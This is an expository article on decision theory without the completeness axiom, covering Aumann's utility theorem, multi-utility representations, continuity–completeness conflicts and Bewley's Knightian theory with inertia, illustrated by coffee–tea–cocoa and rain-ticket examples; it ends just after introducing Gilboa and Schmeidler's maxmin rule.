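# Incomplete preferences in decision theory: Aumann's 1962 paper and multi-utility representations

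## What does the completeness axiom demand, and what did Aumann prove without it?

An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor regards them as equally good. Expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under risk, rules this out with an axiom called completeness. The modern form of the theory comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who adopted the axiom despite doubting it. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann showed how much of the theory still holds without it. Later economists described incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions, and Truman Bewley built a parallel theory for agents who do not know the probabilities they face. The axiom interests philosophers because, together with the theory's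 other axioms, it implies that everything a rational agent values fits on one numerical scale.

### Lotteries and axioms

The theory concerns choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over prizes, such as a 30 percent chance of tea and a 70 percent chance of coffee. A sure prize is a lottery that gives that prize probability 1. Mixing two lotteries p and q gives the lottery αp + (1 − α)q, which amounts to playing p with probability α and q otherwise.

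A preference relation, written ≽ and read "at least as good as", ranks lotteries. It is reflexive (every lottery is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r). The agent prefers p to q, written p ≻ q, when p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not. The agent is indifferent when both hold, and p and q are incomparable when neither holds. The completeness axiom requires that, of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other, which rules out incomparability.

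Independence is the axiom that mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. Suppose a coin toss yields p or q on heads, depending on what the agent chose, and r on tails. The choice matters only on heads, so only the comparison of p with q should count. The axiom also lets us infer the ranking of p and q from the ranking of their mixtures with r. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, defends this inference by arguing that the shared component weakens the difference between the mixtures, so a preference that exists despite it should be even clearer without it. A mixture here is a gamble over its components, not a physical blend. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, remark that few people's tastes would satisfy the axiom for literal blends of coffee,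 milk and sugar.

The continuity axiom requires that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second.

By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for finitely many prizes, a preference relation satisfies completeness, independence and continuity if and only if it can be represented by a function u that gives each prize a number. This means that p ≽ q exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under p as under q. Unless the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

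### Incomparability is not indifference

An agent who expresses no preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may find them incomparable. The two cases look the same, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose the agent is indifferent between p and q, and p+ is slightly better than p. Since p+ ≻ p and p ≽ q, transitivity gives p+ ≽ q. If q ≽ p+ also held, then p ≽ q would imply p ≽ p+, contradicting p+ ≻ p. So the agent must prefer p+ to q, however small the improvement. This argument fails if p and q are incomparable, because p ≽ q doesn't hold, and p+ may also be incomparable with q.

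The test can rule out indifference but cannot confirm it. If a small improvement leaves the agent without a preference, the agent was not indifferent. If the improvement does produce a preference, the original pair may still have been incomparable, with p at the very edge of the range where the two options are incomparable.

Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give a medical example. One treatment offers a patient 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life, and another offers 15 years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 quality-adjusted years for the first and 13.5 for the second, but the patient may well not accept this as a measure of what matters. If the patient cannot choose between the treatments, adding one week to the longer one would probably not settle the choice, which distinguishes incomparability from indifference.

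Karni and Vierø also use the idea in their definitions. They start from strict preference alone and count two options as indifferent when any alternative preferred to either one is also preferred to the other. If the agent prefers neither option to the other but prefers some third alternative to only one of them, the two are noncomparable. The improved treatment is such an alternative.

### Doubts about the axiom

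Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted the completeness axiom. They granted, in a passage that Karni and Vierø use as their epigraph, that it "may even in a way be more realistic" to allow for people who can neither state a preference between two alternatives nor call them equally desirable. McCarthy and colleagues report that elsewhere in the book, von Neumann and Morgenstern called it "very dubious" whether an idealization that treats completeness as valid is appropriate or even convenient. They also raised, but did not develop, the alternative of a many-dimensional utility, which assigns each option a list of numbers. If an option is at least as good as another only when it scores at least as high on every entry, then options scoring (3, 1) and (1, 3) cannot be ranked.

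In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) conceded that all the axioms of utility theory are inaccurate as descriptions of real people, but completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some of the choices the axiom covers are highly hypothetical, and a person who will never face them may feel unable to reach an honest decision. Others are too complex for intuitive insight, and a person might prefer to make no decision at all. People also often have only rough preferences. They can say which of two options is better when the difference is large, but they are unwilling to name an exact break-even point.

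These reasons are not equally strong. A defender of completeness can reply to the argument from complexity that an ideal agent, with unlimited time and insight, would work out the answer. Hypothetical choices show that a person often does not need a preference, but not quite that a rational person may lack one. The rough preferences are harder to explain away, because someone who knows exactly what coffee, tea and cocoa taste like may still have no break-even point, and more thought need not produce one.

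Much turns on what a preference is. If it is whatever a person's choices reveal, then anyone who has to pick will pick something, and completeness comes almost free. If it is a state of mind, a person can pick without having one. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, holds that on one natural conception preferences are obviously incomplete at times, and notes that psychological preference is naturally taken to be incomplete while revealed preference is not. Aumann's argument needs the psychological notion. (Lederman goes on to argue that, once completeness goes, independence is open to challenge too.)

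### Coffee, tea and cocoa

In Aumann's example of a rough preference, an agent prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 percent chance of coffee and a 25 percent chance of tea, but prefers the lottery if the odds are reversed. When the chance of coffee is between 25 and 75 percent, the agent will not commit to a preference.

Write L(t) for the lottery that gives tea with probability t and coffee with probability 1 − t. The two judgements are then

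cocoa ≻ L(1/4) and L(3/4) ≻ cocoa.

Together they imply a preference between tea and coffee, although neither compares the two directly. By transitivity, L(3/4) ≻ L(1/4). L(3/4) is an even mixture of sure tea and L(1/2), while L(1/4) is an even mixture of sure coffee and L(1/2). By independence, we can remove the shared half, so tea ≻ coffee. Independence then implies that the agent prefers any coffee–tea lottery with more tea to any with less.

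Suppose the agent has no preferences beyond those that the two judgements imply. Then L(t) is better than cocoa when t is 3/4 or more, worse when t is 1/4 or less, and incomparable to it in between. The small-improvement test confirms this, since L(0.41) is better than L(0.40) but neither ranks above or below cocoa.

A single utility function can fit such an agent. Let u(coffee) = 0 and u(tea) = 1, which only fixes the zero and the unit, and let u(cocoa) = c. The expected utility of L(t) is then t. The preference for cocoa over L(1/4) requires c to be above 1/4, and the preference for L(3/4) over cocoa requires c to be below 3/4. Any c strictly between these bounds works, and it also fits every implied preference, because expected utilities always satisfy transitivity and independence. The endpoints don't work because if c = 1/4, for example, cocoa and L(1/4) have the same expected utility,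 although the agent prefers cocoa.

A function of this kind is an Aumann utility. Its expectation preserves every strict preference and every indifference, but it also ranks the pairs that the agent finds incomparable.

### The existence theorem

Aumann proved that such a function always exists when there are finitely many prizes. In Fishburn's restatement, the preference relation has to satisfy independence and one weak continuity condition. Under the continuity condition, for any lotteries x, y and z, if z is worse for the agent than every mixture of x and y that gives x positive weight, then the agent does not prefer z to y.

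An agent violates the condition if it cares first about the chance of surviving and uses the chance of winning a euro only to break ties. Let x be certain survival with no euro, y a 90 percent chance of survival with no euro, and z a 90 percent chance of survival plus a euro. Any mixture of x and y that puts some weight on x gives a better than 90 percent chance of survival, so the agent prefers it to z. But when the weight on x falls to zero, the mixture becomes y, and the agent prefers z to y. No utility function fits these preferences, because if the euro adds any utility, a small enough gain in the chance of survival will fail to outweigh it. The agent's preferences are complete, so incompleteness does not cause the problem.

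Fishburn observes that the condition is also necessary. If every such mixture has higher expected utility than z, then y, the limit of the mixtures, has expected utility at least as high as z, so the agent cannot prefer z to y.

According to McCarthy and colleagues, Aumann considered a stronger condition but judged it too strong for his purposes. It has the same premise but concludes that y is at least as good as z. Given independence, this stronger condition is equivalent to a common form of continuity. Only the weaker condition allows an agent to prefer L(t) to cocoa for every tea share above 70 percent but find the two incomparable at exactly 70 percent.

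Such details matter more than they would with complete preferences, because natural-looking continuity axioms can imply completeness without stating it. Under the Archimedean axiom, if a is preferred to b and b to c, then some mixture of a and c is preferred to b, and b is preferred to another such mixture. To see the effect of adding this axiom to continuity in the drinks example, let t* be the point below which the agent no longer prefers L(t) to cocoa. By continuity, L(t*) is at least as good as cocoa. Suppose it were strictly better. Since L(1/4) is worse than cocoa, the Archimedean axiom implies that the agent would prefer some mixture of L(t*) and L(1/4) to cocoa. But that mixture has less tea than L(t*), which contradicts the definition of t*. So the agent must be indifferent between L(t*) and cocoa. Every lottery with less tea is then worse than cocoa, so no L(t) is incomparable to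 cocoa.

Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, prove a general result of this kind without assuming independence. They show that a transitive preference relation must be complete if it is continuous along mixtures, satisfies their Archimedean property, and ranks at least one lottery strictly above another. Their Archimedean property also covers mixtures with incomparable lotteries. A theory of incomplete preferences therefore has to weaken either continuity or this Archimedean property, and Aumann's condition is weak enough to allow either.

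### How the proof works

The proof is geometric. It uses the differences between lotteries, taken prize by prize in the order coffee, tea, cocoa. Cocoa minus L(1/4) is (−3/4, −1/4, 1), and L(3/4) minus cocoa is (1/4, 3/4, −1). By independence, only such differences matter, so if p − q equals r − s and the agent prefers p to q, the agent also prefers r to s. Sums and positive multiples of favourable differences are also favourable. As in the earlier derivation, adding the two differences above favours tea over coffee, because the sum is (−1/2, 1/2, 0), or half of tea minus coffee.

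The preference cone is the set of all positive multiples of differences p − q where p is at least as good as q. A utility function is a list of numbers, one for each prize. Multiplying each number by the matching entry of p − q and adding the results gives the gain in expected utility from q to p. Finding an Aumann utility therefore means finding a flat boundary through the origin, called a hyperplane, that has every strict preference on one side and contains every indifference.

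A standard theorem on convex sets gives a boundary with no strict preference on the wrong side. Some strict preferences may still lie on the boundary, where the gain in expected utility would be zero. Fishburn, who works with strict preferences, handles these by induction on the number of dimensions. This step uses the continuity condition, which guarantees that no strict preference points in exactly the opposite direction to another, or to a limit of others.

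With three drinks, the differences span a plane, and the cone is the wedge between the two arrows just computed. Many lines through the origin keep the wedge strictly to one side, and tilting the line from one extreme to the other moves c from 1/4 to 3/4. For an agent with complete preferences, the wedge widens to a half-plane and only one line remains, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is unique, unlike Aumann's.

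### Infinitely many prizes, and two corrections

With n prizes, the lotteries form a space of n − 1 dimensions, so an induction on dimension finishes. With infinitely many prizes, the induction may not finish, and the theorem fails. Aumann showed that his condition does not guarantee a utility in spaces of uncountable dimension. Kannai (1963), in *Existence of a utility in infinite dimensional partially ordered spaces*, gave an example with no utility in a space of countable dimension, the smallest infinite dimension. He also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a utility to exist in various spaces.

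McCarthy and colleagues show that in countable dimension, independence and the stronger continuity condition that Aumann set aside are enough to guarantee a utility function that respects every strict preference. They also show that this fails in uncountable dimension. Their counterexample contains an uncountable sequence of prizes, each better than all that come after it. A utility function would have to leave a gap between the values of each prize and the next. Every gap would contain a fraction, and no two gaps could share one. There are only countably many fractions, so no such function exists.

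In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, Aumann (1964) announced that Theorem B of the 1962 paper "is false as it stands". The theorem becomes true if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if either of two stronger conditions replaces the original Archimedean assumption. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. The existence theorem for finitely many prizes stands. Fishburn (1970) restates it with Aumann's weak condition and proves a close variant in full. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* page lists one more corrigendum by Aumann, from 2019, for an error it describes as minor.

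### What a single function leaves out

Even where an Aumann utility exists, it describes the agent less well than a utility function in the standard theory does. If c = 1/2 in the drinks example, cocoa has utility 0.5 and L(0.4), the lottery with a 40 percent chance of tea, has expected utility 0.4. The function therefore ranks cocoa higher, although the agent has no preference between them. If c = 0.3, it ranks L(0.4) higher. Aumann acknowledged this limitation. Any two real numbers can be ordered, but the agent's preferences leave some lotteries unordered, so a higher expected utility cannot always mean a preference.

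The function also doesn't determine the agent's preferences. The function with c = 1/2 fits the agent in the example, but it fits equally well an agent with complete preferences whose break-even point is a 50 percent chance of tea, and an agent whose only preference is for tea over coffee.

The function can still help the agent choose. If the agent picks the available option with the highest expected utility, no other available option is strictly preferred to it, since a strictly preferred option would have a higher expected utility. This holds for every admissible c, so the agent could take either the cocoa or L(0.4) without acting against any preference. Whether a series of such choices could leave the agent worse off is a separate question. The gap in the preferences appears only when the admissible values are considered together. Cocoa has a higher expected utility than L(0.4) for some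 of them and a lower one for others, but it has a higher expected utility than L(1/4) for all of them.

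## When can a set of utility functions represent incomplete preferences exactly?

An Aumann utility for the drinks example needs one value c for cocoa, and any value we pick adds rankings that the agent does not have. We can instead keep every admissible value, and count one lottery as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high for all of them. An expected multi-utility representation does this in general. It is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

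p ≽ q if and only if every u in U has at least as high an expected value under p as under q.

The agent prefers p to q when at least one function in U has a higher expectation under p than under q and none has a lower one. The agent is indifferent when every function has the same expectation under both. The two lotteries are incomparable when some function has a higher expectation under p and another has a higher expectation under q, which is possible only if U contains more than one function.

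### The theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that independence and continuity are exactly what such a representation requires. Their theorem covers lotteries over a compact metric space of prizes. A metric space is a set with a distance between any two members, and it is compact if every sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member. Every finite set of prizes is compact. So is the set of all sums of money from zero to a million euros, but the set of all sums without an upper limit is not. On a compact metric space, a preference relation satisfies independence and continuity if and only if it has an expected multi-utility representation by a closed and convex set of continuous functions. (A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, and a closed set contains every limit of its members.)

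First-order stochastic dominance is a familiar incomplete ranking of this kind. One money lottery dominates another if, for every sum, it gives at least as high a chance of receiving that sum or more. The set of all continuous increasing functions represents this ranking. A sure €50 is incomparable to an even chance of €0 or €100, because some increasing functions give the sure sum a higher expected utility and others give the gamble a higher one. Dubra and colleagues show that if an agent satisfies both axioms and always prefers a strictly dominating lottery, some set of nondecreasing functions represents the agent's preferences. For any two sums, at least one function in that set gives the larger sum a higher value.

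The theorem makes precise the many-dimensional utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern had suggested. Aumann had guessed at what they meant but could not see how to develop it. Shapley and Baucells (1998) came close to the 2004 theorem in *Multiperson Utility*. McCarthy and colleagues explain that the two proved an exact representation exists whenever the preference cone has an interior in a suitable sense, which is always true with finitely many prizes. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, accordingly credit both the 1998 and 2004 papers for the finite case. The 2004 theorem also covers infinite prize sets and guarantees that each function in the representation is the expectation of a utility function on prizes. Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024), who apply this framework to comparisons between populations of different sizes,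 note that much recent work on incomplete preferences uses it.

### The preference cone in the drinks example

In the drinks example, U contains the functions with u(coffee) = 0, u(tea) = 1 and u(cocoa) = c, for every c from 1/4 to 3/4. The endpoints belong to the set although neither is an Aumann utility. Cocoa ties with L(1/4) at c = 1/4, but it is still represented as strictly preferred because it has the higher expected utility for every other c in the set. If t lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4, L(t) has a higher expected utility than cocoa when c is below t and a lower one when c is above t, so the two are incomparable.

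The preference cone covers all pairs of lotteries, including those that mix all three drinks. Let x and y be the changes in the chances of coffee and tea when the agent moves from q to p. The chance of cocoa changes by −(x + y), so expected utility changes by

y − c(x + y) = (1 − c)y − cx.

This is at least zero exactly when 3y ≥ x for c = 1/4, and exactly when y ≥ 3x for c = 3/4. The expression is linear in c, so if it is at least zero at both endpoints, it is at least zero everywhere between them. The cone therefore consists of all changes with 3y ≥ x and y ≥ 3x.

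With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical, the cone is a wedge about 127 degrees wide that opens to the upper left. One edge runs from the origin through (1, 3), the direction from cocoa to L(3/4). The other runs from the origin through (−3, −1), the direction from L(1/4) to cocoa. The mirror image of the wedge, at the lower right, contains the changes for the worse. Between the two wedges are two gaps of about 53 degrees each, and any change that falls in a gap connects two incomparable lotteries.

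Suppose q gives coffee, tea and cocoa with chances of 10, 20 and 70 percent. A lottery with chances of 20, 60 and 20 percent differs from q by x = 0.1 and y = 0.4. This change satisfies both inequalities, so the agent prefers the lottery to q. A lottery with chances of 20, 40 and 40 percent differs from q by x = 0.1 and y = 0.2. This change violates y ≥ 3x, and the reverse change violates 3y ≥ x, so the agent cannot rank this lottery against q.

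### From the axioms to the functions

Any set of utility functions yields preferences that satisfy independence and continuity, because expectations preserve mixtures and limits. The converse, which requires constructing the functions from the axioms, is harder to prove.

The proof begins by turning the preferences into a cone. Dubra and colleagues assume only that mixing p and q with a third lottery r preserves a ranking p ≽ q. They derive the reverse inference, from the mixtures back to p and q, by an argument that comes from Shapley and Baucells. Suppose that ½p + ½r ≽ ½q + ½r. Mixing both sides with p, at a weight of 1/3, gives

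⅔p + ⅓r ≽ ⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r.

Mixing both sides with q instead gives

⅓p + ⅓q + ⅓r ≽ ⅔q + ⅓r.

Transitivity gives ⅔p + ⅓r ≽ ⅔q + ⅓r, the same ranking with less of r in the mixtures. Repeating the argument raises the weight on p and q from 2/3 to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on towards 1, and continuity gives p ≽ q. Favourable differences then form a convex cone, as in Aumann's proof.

The next step is to show that this cone is closed. Each of its members has the form λ(p − q), where λ is a positive number and p ≽ q. When a sequence of members converges, its limit must also be in the cone. Continuity would guarantee this if the lotteries and the multipliers λ each converged, but the multipliers might grow without bound while the two lotteries in each pair became more alike. The proof excludes this by cancelling whatever probability the two lotteries share. For example, L(0.41) and L(0.40) share a 40 percent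 chance of tea and a 59 percent chance of coffee, and cancelling these leaves one hundredth of the difference between sure tea and sure coffee. The remaining lotteries in each pair do not overlap and stay a fixed distance apart, so the multipliers must stay bounded. Because the prize space is compact, some subsequence of the lotteries converges, and by continuity the ranking also holds in the limit. When there are infinitely many prizes, the proof uses a theorem by Krein and Šmulian to show that checking sequences is enough to establish that the cone is closed.

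If p ≽ q does not hold for two lotteries p and q, then p − q lies outside the cone. Because the cone is closed and convex, some hyperplane through the origin has the whole cone on one side and p − q strictly on the other. This hyperplane corresponds to a continuous utility function v whose expectation respects every weak preference the agent has but is lower under p than under q. The set U of all continuous functions that respect the agent's weak preferences contains such a v for every weak preference the agent lacks. So if every function in U has at least as high an expectation under p as under q, then p ≽ q.

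Aumann needed a single hyperplane with every strict preference strictly on one side. Here each missing preference has its own hyperplane, and that hyperplane may touch the cone. In the drinks example, the function with c = 3/4 shows that L(0.4) is not at least as good as cocoa, and the function with c = 1/4 shows that cocoa is not at least as good as L(0.4).

The representation fails if the cone is not closed. Suppose the agent prefers L(t) to cocoa for every t above 3/4 but finds them incomparable at exactly 3/4. Every function that respects these preferences has c at or below 3/4, and so gives L(3/4) at least as high an expected utility as cocoa. The representation therefore adds the missing edge of the cone, ranking L(3/4) at least as high as cocoa when the agent does not. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, proves a general version for preferences over sure alternatives,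 without lotteries. A trade is at least weakly favourable under every admissible utility function exactly when it lies in the cone or is a limit of trades in the cone.

### Which sets represent the same preferences

Several sets can represent the same preferences. In the drinks example, the two functions with c = 1/4 and c = 3/4 are enough, since they determine both edges of the cone. In general, we can enlarge a set by multiplying its functions by positive numbers, adding constants to them, adding them together or taking limits, without changing the preferences it represents. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets represent the same preferences if and only if, once we include all constant functions, they generate the same closed convex cone of functions. That cone is also the largest set that represents the preferences. This result holds even without compactness, as long as the functions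 are continuous and bounded. When preferences are complete, a single function u is enough, and the cone contains only functions of the form au + b with a ≥ 0, which is the uniqueness result of the standard theory.

Because of the uniqueness result, we cannot tell from preferences alone whether the agent hesitates between two values for cocoa or among all the values from 1/4 to 3/4. This limits how we can interpret the functions. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, interprets them as the agent's possible future tastes. Dubra and colleagues also mention groups, such as coalitions, in which each member has a separate utility function.

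We can also use the set to construct an Aumann utility. We choose a sequence of functions from U that comes arbitrarily close to every member of U, and add them up with positive weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. If the agent is indifferent between p and q, every term, and therefore the sum, has the same expectation under both. If the agent prefers p, no term has a lower expectation under p and at least one has a higher expectation, so the sum has a higher expectation under p. In the drinks example, putting weight k on the function with c = 3/4 and weight 1 − k on the function with c = 1/4 gives a function with c = 1/4 + k/2. If both weights are positive, c lies strictly between 1/4 and 3/4, as an Aumann utility requires.

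This construction works on every compact metric space of prizes, so the failures that Aumann and Kannai found in infinite dimensions do not arise there. Dubra and colleagues suggest that Aumann's conclusions about infinite prize sets were "overly pessimistic", because his counterexample did not concern lotteries. But they assume a stronger continuity axiom than he did.

### A conflict between continuity axioms

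Continuity and the Archimedean axiom together would leave no L(t) incomparable to cocoa. The preferences in the drinks example satisfy continuity but violate the Archimedean axiom. Any mixture of L(3/4) and L(1/4) with some weight on L(1/4) has less than a 75 percent chance of tea, so the agent does not prefer it to cocoa.

The graph shows why. The change from cocoa to L(3/4) lies on an edge of the wedge, and a small step in the wrong direction leads out of it. To satisfy both axioms, the agent would have to be indifferent along the edge. But indifference would also put the opposite direction in the cone. A convex cone in the plane that contains a full line and a strict preference is a half-plane, so the preferences would be complete.

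Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, found this conflict in a much more general setting. His theorem applies to any connected space of options, meaning one that does not split into two separate open parts. Suppose that at least one option is strictly better than another. Suppose also that, for every option, the set of options at least as good and the set of options at most as good are both closed, while the set of strictly better options and the set of strictly worse options are both open. Then the preferences are complete.

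Much of this holds because two incomparable options in a connected space cannot have a common inferior or a common superior. Suppose v and w are incomparable and y is worse than both. Any option that is at most as good as both v and w must be worse than both, because indifference to either would make v and w comparable. The set of options worse than both is therefore both open and closed. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed, but this set contains y and does not contain v, so y cannot exist. The argument for a common superior is similar.

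*Continuity and completeness under risk* (Dubra, 2011) derives a version for lotteries over finitely many prizes from axioms about mixtures. Given independence and at least one strict preference, any two of completeness, an Archimedean axiom, and Herstein and Milnor's continuity axiom imply the third. The continuity axiom requires that the weights α for which αp + (1 − α)q is at least as good as r form a closed set. Dubra's Archimedean axiom is stronger than the usual one. It requires that if the agent prefers p to q, then for any third lottery r, some mixture of p and r is also better than q, even if r and q are incomparable.

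*Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders* (McCarthy and Mikkola 2017) extends Dubra's theorem to infinitely many prizes and shows that the difference between the two Archimedean axioms matters. With the usual axiom, preferences can remain incomplete, but only if the lotteries fall into separate groups, with complete preferences inside each group and no comparisons between groups. An agent who prefers tea to coffee but never compares lotteries that differ in their chance of cocoa has preferences of this kind. McCarthy and Mikkola regard this pattern as unrealistic, because people who cannot compare two options can usually imagine something better than both. The agent in the earlier drinks example, for instance, prefers sure tea both to cocoa and to L(1/2).

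McCarthy and Mikkola call their theorem an impossibility result. Both kinds of continuity axiom express the natural idea that no difference in value is infinitely small compared with another, yet together they lead to completeness, which many critics reject. The drinks example counts against one response they list, which is to treat the theorem as a new argument for completeness. The agent in that example treats no difference as infinitely small, and the Archimedean axiom fails only at the edge of the incomparable range, where a slightly lower chance of tea turns a preference into no preference. If the agent instead had no preference at the edges, the Archimedean axiom would hold and continuity would fail. It is hard to see why the rationality of incomplete preferences should depend on what happens at two exact percentages. A theorist can reasonably choose whichever axiom is more convenient,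 and Bewley's theory of unknown probabilities uses the Archimedean kind.

### More general spaces

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds with a weaker continuity axiom or without compactness. McCarthy and colleagues partly answered the continuity question by studying mixture spaces, which are sets whose members can be mixed like lotteries. They show that independence and mixture continuity (the Herstein–Milnor axiom) guarantee an exact representation if the space has countable dimension. But on every mixture space of uncountable dimension, some preferences satisfy both axioms and have no exact representation. Lotteries over an infinite compact metric space form a space of uncountable dimension, so mixture continuity cannot replace the stronger axiom in the 2004 theorem.

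The counterexample adapts a construction by Victor Klee. A trade here is the difference between two options. The construction uses one trade, b₀, and uncountably many others, none of which is a combination of the rest. For any n of the other trades, the agent accepts b₀ together with a fraction 1/n² of each. The agent does not accept b₀ alone.

An exact representation needs a function that gives b₀ a negative value, say −δ, and gives every accepted package a value of at least zero. Any n of the other trades must then have a total value of at least δn², so their average must be at least δn. If there are only countably many trades, we can meet this requirement by giving the kth trade the value 2δk. If there are uncountably many, infinitely many of them must have values below some common number N. When we take n of these, with n greater than N/δ, their average is below the required δn, so no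 suitable function exists.

Preferences on a space of uncountable dimension still have an exact representation if they also satisfy a condition that McCarthy and colleagues call countable domination. This requires a countable list of weak preferences such that any weak preference is at most finitely many times as strong as one on the list. The interior condition that Shapley and Baucells used is equivalent to a list with a single entry. Dubra and colleagues had objected that it was hard to see what axiom about preferences could justify the interior condition. McCarthy and colleagues answer by stating both conditions directly in terms of preferences.

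Some versions of the theorem do not require a compact prize space. Leonetti reports that Evren extended the theorem to some larger prize spaces, for lotteries whose possible prizes lie in a compact set. Ok and Weaver proved a version for a broad class of metric spaces, using utility functions with bounded slope.

The continuity axiom in the 2004 theorem requires a closed graph, meaning that the pairs (p, q) with p ≽ q form a closed set. McCarthy and colleagues show that if preferences on a mixture space have an exact representation, they have a closed graph in the space's natural topology. They could not determine whether the converse holds, and the question appears to be still open. Leonetti settled a related question, raised by Dubra and colleagues, about lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes. For these lotteries, independence and continuity along sequences guarantee an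 exact representation if the whole prize set is countable, but not if it is uncountable. Leonetti's counterexample does not show that a closed graph is insufficient, because continuity along sequences is generally a weaker requirement.

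## What does Bewley's theory say when probabilities are unknown, and do people choose that way?

In the drinks example, the agent knows every probability and is unsure only how much cocoa is worth. But people often know what each outcome is worth to them and not how likely it is. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, as at a roulette wheel, from uncertainty, where they don't, as with a bet on an untested drug. Bewley (1986) formalized this distinction in *Knightian Decision Theory*. He dropped completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added an assumption, which he called inertia, about the status quo.

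### Acts and Bewley's rule

Bewley's theory ranks acts instead of lotteries. An act assigns a prize, or a lottery over prizes, to each possible state of the world. Buying a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow is an act with two relevant states, rain and no rain. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state, so only the lottery's known probabilities matter. Acts can be mixed state by state, so the independence and continuity axioms can be stated for acts as well as lotteries.

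If preferences over acts are complete and satisfy the other standard axioms, the agent behaves as if guided by one probability distribution over the states. Bewley's agent has a set Π of distributions and one utility function u. The agent prefers act f to act g if and only if

the expected utility of f is higher than that of g under every distribution in Π.

Nau (2006) notes in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* that this is the multi-utility representation with the roles of probabilities and utilities reversed. The proof again separates a convex cone from a point outside it. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009) prove a version for weak preference. Here f is at least as good as g when f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in a closed, convex set, and this set is unique. Besides independence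 and continuity, they assume that preferences over constant acts are complete, and that one act is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every state.

The two versions differ when one option is never worse than another but may be only equally good. Suppose someone offers the agent a free rain ticket, and the agent thinks the chance of rain might be zero. Under the weak version, the agent prefers having the ticket, because it is never worse than nothing and may be better. Under Bewley's strict rule, the agent has no preference, because the ticket is worth nothing if the chance of rain is zero.

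### Inertia and the price of a rain ticket

Bewley's rule determines what the agent prefers, but not what the agent does when neither option is preferred. For those cases, Bewley adds a separate assumption called inertia, under which the agent gives up the status quo only for something strictly preferred to it. Someone could accept the ranking but choose between incomparable options in some other way.

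Suppose the agent's probabilities of rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, and utility is proportional to money for small sums. If the chance of rain is π, buying the ticket at price x has an expected gain of π − x, which is positive for every π in the range only if x is below 0.3. Selling a ticket, which means promising to pay 1 if it rains, has an expected gain of x − π, which is positive for every π in the range only if x is above 0.6. So the agent buys below 0.3, sells above 0.6 and does not trade in between. An agent with the single probability 0.45 would buy at any price below 0.45 and sell at any price above it.

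At a price of 0.5 the agent is not indifferent, since the agent would still not buy at 0.49. The choice also depends on whether the agent already owns a ticket. At 0.5, an agent who owns one keeps it, while an agent with the same beliefs but no ticket does not buy one.

We can find the agent's range of probabilities without assuming anything about the utility of money. Karni and Vierø compare such a ticket with lotteries that pay the same prize with a known chance r. The agent prefers the ticket when r is below 0.3 and the lottery when r is above 0.6, and cannot rank them in between. They use the width of this range, here 0.3, to measure how incomplete the agent's beliefs about rain are, and prove that this width doesn't depend on the size of the prizes or the agent's attitude to risk.

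### Markets and portfolios

Inertia makes trade rarer. Suppose a second agent's probabilities run from 0.5 to 0.8. The second agent buys only below 0.5, and the first sells only above 0.6, so no price suits both. If they instead held single probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65, they could trade at any price between those numbers. Under Bewley's theory, two agents trade only if their ranges do not overlap.

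The same thing happens in Karni and Vierø's portfolio model. An investor holds equal numbers of two securities, one paying 1 if it rains and the other 1 if it stays dry, and so has the same wealth in either case. Let q be the price of a rain security measured in dry ones. If the investor's probabilities of rain range from 0.3 to 0.6, there is no reason to trade as long as q lies between 0.3/0.7 and 0.6/0.4, or about 0.43 and 1.5. An investor with the single probability 0.45 would refrain from trading only at a price of about 0.82. Attitudes to risk do not affect these limits, because wealth is equal in both states, so the marginal utilities cancel.

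Outside the limits, the investor trades, but the theory no longer predicts exactly how much. Suppose the investor starts with 100 of each security, has logarithmic utility, and faces a price of q = 2. The best number of rain securities to hold is then 150π, which runs from 45 to 90 as π runs from 0.3 to 0.6. Any number in this range is a maximal option. Inertia narrows the range to between about 80 and 90, because the new holding must beat the old one under every probability. Selling down to 45, for example, would be worse than not trading if π = 0.6. Karni and Vierø prove that making beliefs and tastes more incomplete widens the set of portfolios an investor might choose and increases inertia.

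Without inertia, incomplete preferences can instead lead to trade. Karni and Vierø cite a result by Chambers and Melkonyan (2020) that even identical agents may trade when each has a continuum of holdings that they cannot rank.

### The maxmin rule

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed a different use for a set of probabilities. Under their maxmin rule, a person values each act at its lowest expected utility over the set and prefers the act with the higher value. Since every act gets one number, the ranking is complete.

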